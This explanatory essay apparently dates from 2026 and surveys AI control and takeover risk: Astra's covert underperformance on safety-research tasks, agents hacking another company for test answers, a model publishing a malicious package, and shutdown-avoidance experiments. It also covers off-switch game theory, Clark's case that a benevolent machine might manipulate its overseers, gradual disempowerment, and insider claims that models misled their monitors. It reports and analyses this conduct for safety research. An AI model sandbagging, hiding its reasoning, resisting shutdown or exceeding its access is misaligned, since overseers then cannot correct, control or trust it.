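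OpenAI gave Astra pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. Only names, comments and documentation differed, so one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* ("OpenAI reveals abnormal behaviour in GPT-6 Astra") reports that Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the other, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

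OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see what accounted for the gap of 6 percentage points. The gap was still 5 points without the open refusals, and 4.7 without runs in which the model's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 only when OpenAI removed every run in which the model expressed even brief ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the poor work but does not prove they caused it, since the tasks that raised doubts may have differed in other ways.

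In everyday use, too, Astra's reasoning showed it deciding to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of employees' requests about safety and 0.11 per cent of requests about capabilities. Both figures are small, but they count only the cases in which the model wrote its decision down.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects the main interpretations. Marcus Williams saw no evidence of strategy and suggested that the model finds safety research tasks "sketchy" but does not want to refuse openly. Such research often involves training a model to misbehave or evade a monitor, which resembles what companies train models to refuse. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon also thought the motive was not especially malicious. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help. Nate Soares argued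 that the surprise showed developers do not understand what is going on inside their models and should back off.

The evidence better supports the innocent explanation. When OpenAI told the model to be careful, the gap grew by half, as one would expect of an over-cautious model. OpenAI found no sign in the model's reasoning that it was trying to obstruct safety research as a strategy or to influence decisions about its own release, although it could not rule out motives the model had not written down. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. One automated grader scored quiet underperformance above both open refusal and full help, but OpenAI could not establish that this was the cause.

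Indifference to human welfare does not explain this behaviour, because an indifferent system would have no ethical doubts to act on and no obvious reason to work less on the same code when the comments in it mentioned safety. The case suggests that training on human values can partly succeed and still produce a system that acts against its makers' wishes without telling them.

### Systems that people can still stop

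None of the incidents so far has to be explained by a lasting goal that a system carries from one task to the next. A tendency to pursue passing test results, pressure to finish and poor judgment about what is real explain most of them. This supports sceptics such as Boudry, who think that today's systems have only narrow aims. The incidents also show that a system can do harm without a lasting goal, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company to get test answers.

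The damage was modest, but this is weak evidence of restraint because outside events often limited the harm. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it. The library removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and the model was preparing another when its session ran out of time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When one such model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI still controlled it, and so was able to pause access and change the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited use.

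Good behaviour is also hard to extrapolate. A system that cooperates while a takeover would probably fail may attempt one once its chances improve. Until then, it could behave exactly like a harmless system. If both kinds of system would pass a test 99 per cent of the time, someone who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that a system would attempt a takeover should still see a 10 per cent chance after any number of passes.

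Despite this argument, some observations of AI systems are still useful. Many current models cheat in plain view for no lasting gain, so clearly not all of them are patient strategists. Training also changes their habits, as the difference between Mythos 5 and its successor shows. If a more powerful system were built with the same methods, habits that current models had shown across many different situations would give some indication of how it would behave.

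Developers cannot safely create the situation that matters most, in which a system really can prevent people from correcting it. They can only simulate it, and a capable system may notice the simulation. In October 2026, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because of the limits on what those models could do.

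## Whether people can keep control of faster and more capable machines

The argument's last premise is that people could not correct a dangerous machine in time. This premise concerns machines that are faster and more capable than the people overseeing them, not today's systems, which people can still stop. Norbert Wiener thought that speed alone could prevent people from controlling a machine.

### Learning of an error too late

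Wiener accepted that people could in principle understand any machine they built, but a machine may finish its task long before anyone works out what it was doing. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it, however good the brakes are. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory likewise learns six months too late that production should have stopped.

A power switch isn't enough to keep a machine under control, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles but can't stand because the brain gets no information about the position of the limbs. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and can't make it stop. If he had to search his master's library for the right spell, Wiener wrote, he might drown before he found it.

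A language model that writes 50 words a second produces about 4.3 million words in a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 36 days to read them. A company may run thousands of copies of the model at once.

People have long controlled fast processes by deciding in advance when they should stop. A fuse cuts off a dangerous current faster than any electrician could. This works for dangers that engineers can describe beforehand, but Wiener worried about machines that learn, because they may make mistakes that nobody foresaw. His argument is weaker for machines that depend on slow physical work, since someone will probably notice a factory that takes two years to build. It applies best to software. For example, outside systems installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package before the library could remove it.

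### Babies, voters and shareholders

Hinton often remarks that he knows of very few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and that the clearest is a baby's control over its mother. In August 2026, he told Egan that he expected AI systems to form more complex intentions and become better at escaping control as they got smarter. Speaking of cyberattacks, he pointed out that a defender has to stop every attempt, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. The same applies to containing a machine, because a barrier that works 99.9 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a thousand independent attempts.

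Fei-Fei Li, who was on a panel with Hinton that week, objected to "doomerism" and described AI as a powerful tool that can do good or harm. If AI is only a tool, we learn little about control by comparing its intelligence with ours, because a tool has no aims that could conflict with its user's. But the word "tool" fits a chatbot better than an agent that works on its own for days.

Hinton's example of the baby shows how limited such control can be. A baby can get its parents out of bed at three in the morning by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives. Even this influence depends on the parents caring about the baby.

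Voters are a better counterexample. Most know much less about the economy than the officials who manage it, but they can remove a government they think has failed. They don't have to understand every policy, because they can judge the results, and rival politicians are eager to point out mistakes. Shareholders also control managers who know far more about the business than they do. They can tie the managers' pay to the share price, hire auditors and go to court. These methods sometimes fail. Enron's managers hid the company's debts for years, and its shareholders lost almost everything when it collapsed in 2001.

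These cases refute the general claim that the less intelligent cannot control the more intelligent. But the difference in ability is small by the standards of this debate, and the less capable side can get help from others. For example, an auditor can understand a manager's accounts and explain them to a judge. If machines became so capable that only other machines could check their work, people would need a reason to trust the machines doing the checking.

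Wiener's example was the educated Greek slave of a less intelligent Roman. He supposed that such slaves must often have dominated their masters. A master who always followed his slave's advice would still have owned the slave and could have sold him at any time, but the slave would have been making the decisions.

### The off-switch game

A machine usually has a reason to resist being switched off, since staying on helps with most goals. Control would be much easier if it had its own reasons to allow it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would do better not to interfere with its off switch. The machine's goal is to do whatever is best for a particular human, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action it is considering at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

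Suppose the machine estimates that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, and the human always judges correctly, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is better, even though the action will probably help, because the human's choice carries information about whether the action is good, which a random shutdown would not.

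Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly at the same rate e for good and bad actions, waiting is worth 6 − 10e.

| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

Waiting for the human is no longer worthwhile once the human's error rate passes 40 per cent, which is also the machine's own chance of being wrong. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the machine estimates that the action is more likely to be good than bad, it should defer only if the human errs less often than it would. A machine that was 99 per cent sure would defer only to someone who erred less than 1 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off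 switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

They also proved a version in which the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is σ²r − |μ|c, where r measures how strongly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its true value, and c is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows when the machine is less certain about the goal. When the machine expects a larger benefit or harm, each mistaken correction loses more value.

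A widening gap in ability would weaken a machine's incentive to leave its off switch alone, because the machine would make fewer mistakes about what people want and people would make more mistakes about proposals they could no longer follow. This does no harm if the machine's confidence is justified. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one minus 10, and a blocked one zero. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and the human reviewing its proposals errs 5 per cent of the time, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting for the human is worth 9.4. If the machine believes it is right 99 per cent of the time but is right only 60 per cent of the time, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5. The machine will still act at once because it relies on its own estimate, so it has little reason to leave the switch alone when its overconfidence makes people need it most.

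Designers can't solve this by making a machine extremely unsure of what people want, because it then couldn't identify useful actions to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) says the level of uncertainty must be finely balanced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human is the machine's only source of information in their game. If the machine could learn the human's wishes in another way, it might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself. The philosopher Sven Neth has since pointed out that a machine might not value learning at all, or might not expect people's choices to reveal their real preferences.

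The result assumes that the machine shares the human's goals. A machine that values the action at 10 regardless of its effect on people would get 10 by acting at once but an expected 6 by waiting, because a human with perfect judgment would stop it four times in ten. The human's decision would give it no information relevant to its goal. The game shows how people might keep control of a well-meaning machine that is unsure of its aims, but the same mechanism would not protect them from an indifferent one.

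### How hard shutdown would have to be

In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues called a machine "corrigible" if it lets its makers alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, repairs its own safety measures and keeps these properties as it changes. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks only whether it would be hard to build a competent machine that shuts down on request when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe. He argues that each of the main reasons for expecting this to be hard needs further premises.

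One reason a machine might resist being switched off is that staying on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that a machine may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. We can't conclude that it would resist without knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. A catastrophe would also set back most goals, so the argument has to assume that the machine cares little about human welfare or cares more about something else.

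The experiments on shutdown have a similar gap. In a larger version of Palisade's test with 13 models, the three most capable avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers told Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction, its rate fell to 2 per cent. Only some maths problems were at stake, and Thorstad thinks the results for most of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

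Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, a machine that prefers what will happen if it stays on will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing its off button. Thorstad's main reply compares such a machine to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. A machine might likewise prefer to stay on only until someone asks it to shut down, because the request is evidence that something has gone wrong and because a machine that respects people's wishes would dislike ignoring it. Thorstad admits that his dog does not always obey him, but says it would not attack him.

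Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made a different argument in 2023. They assumed that a machine is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its behaviour in training, and showed that in some new situations most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad answers that someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one. He argues that giving them more options, such as using the snake to frighten children, hardly makes them less likely to behave well. He thinks current AI systems also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, though not perfectly.

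Overestimating the danger can lead people to accept unnecessary losses in performance. One proposed remedy trains a machine to have no preference about how long it runs. If the machine could collect one coin in a short run or a hundred in a long one, and chose between them at random, it would average 50.5 coins, about half of what it could have collected. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and wants to know how serious the danger is before anyone accepts them.

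His paper shows the arguments are incomplete, but it doesn't show that shutdown would be easy. Anyone who already believes a capable machine would probably be indifferent to people can supply the missing premise. The incidents that came to light the next month also gave mixed evidence about whether requests work. In replays of Mythos 5's intrusion, a reminder to stay within the exercise usually stopped the model at first, but lost much of its effect within a few steps.

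In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues the opposing case, that even a machine with a kind goal could have a reason to weaken human control. Clark's machine treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Suppose it will achieve something worth 100 if left alone and nothing if people override it. A 5 per cent chance of an override lowers the expected value from 100 to 95, whether its goal is paperclips or human happiness, so the machine gains by making an override less likely.

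A machine whose goal was human happiness would have no reason to kill people, but it might make itself indispensable, or influence the few people with the power to stop it, so that people kept a right of veto but never used it. Clark points out that a goal based on total human welfare would hardly discourage this. If 1,000 people out of 8 billion controlled the machine, even completely ruining their lives would reduce total welfare by only one part in eight million, and everyone else could be well fed and content.

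Clark accepts that nobody knows how many real systems would treat their goals as settled, and that a machine with an incentive to do something will not necessarily do it. The argument also depends on what the machine's kindness consists of, because a machine that cared about people's decisions as well as their happiness would count manipulating its overseers as a loss. Clark and Hadfield-Menell agree on the central point that a machine has reason to preserve human control if it expects to learn something from being corrected.

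### Losing control without a rebellion

People could also lose control without any machine resisting them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

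In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of national output at around 60 per cent for over a century. Workers spend their wages, so companies have to make things that workers want. If machines did the work, workers would receive less of the money, and companies would have less reason to make what they want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

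Machines could also end up in charge without anyone deciding that they should be. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One has people check every important decision and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other leaves the decisions to machines and grows by 15 per cent. After twenty years, the second firm is about six times as large as the first. Machines now make most of the decisions in that market, although the second firm's managers only wanted to keep up with competitors.

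Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people start with 60 units of income in an economy of 100. If the economy grows to 2,000 and their share falls to 10 per cent, they have 200 units. They are much richer but have far less influence over what the economy produces, which is relative disempowerment. If machines' demand for land and energy also makes food and housing four times as expensive, the 200 units buy only as much of these as 50 did before, so people are worse off than when they started. Absolute disempowerment is the extreme case, in which people cannot meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich.

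People might try to use one institution to repair another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on influencing voters and governments. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

In a letter reprinted by Pessimists Archive, Samuel Butler wrote that more people every day were devoting their lives to tending machines. He argued that if people found it impossible to give up their machines, this would prove that their servitude had already begun. By that test, people lost control long ago, because no modern city could feed itself without machinery. Yet people still decide what the machinery is for, so depending on machines is not enough to make people powerless. Butler thought machines' dependence on people protected people, and Kulveit and colleagues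 describe what might happen when that dependence ends.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like theirs treat society as if it would slide towards catastrophe without resisting. These accounts describe only feedbacks that make the problem worse. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI may organise, strike or change governments while they still have power. Jedlička calls the upheaval this could cause a social singularity, and thinks it might arrive before the technology that people fear.

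This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the resistance could still fail. Rules can sometimes remove the pressure to compete. Autopilots do much of the flying on modern airliners, but regulators still require two pilots, so no airline can undercut the others by flying with only one. The rule works because aviation authorities can ground an airline that breaks it. It would be harder to stop rival armies from handing decisions to machines.

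Countries with a lot of oil offer a partial test of how governments treat people whose taxes they don't need. The test is only partial because these governments still need people to run their offices and armies. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when companies discovered its oil in 1969. Good institutions may therefore outlast the economic conditions that helped to create them, at least for several decades.

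### What evaluators and insiders reported in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a review published on October 20, METR's best guess was that the new estimate was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

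METR had already relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A system's inability to carry out a takeover is a good reason for reassurance, but it will stop holding as models improve, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Tests may also understate what models can do. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may understand more about how people monitor them. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model could deliberately do badly on a test to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability it was hiding.

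Outsiders can test a company's strongest models only if the company lets them. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and producing data, although the company had no plans to release it. Keeping a model inside a company protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but it also gives the model access to the place where people build its successors.

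On November 24, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, the sources described tests in which the systems had become difficult or, at times, impossible to control. Some models had hidden how they reached their answers or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

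Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of the insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to halt training. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers had not yet found a reliable technical solution, and that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security.

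These accounts are hard to assess because the sources are anonymous and the published summaries do not describe the failed tests in detail. A model that ignores an instruction and a model that breaks out of a secure network could both count as difficult to control. But there were many sources, and they had little to gain financially from the story. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the morning Axios published it. Neither company denied the central claim in its published response. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back even at a cost.

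It is uncertain whether either company would slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone, because they don't think they can safely slow down by themselves. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for abandoning a commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a company has far more influence on the rest of the industry if it stays at the frontier. He also listed costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including restricting its Mythos models to selected partners from February until June while it built stronger safeguards.
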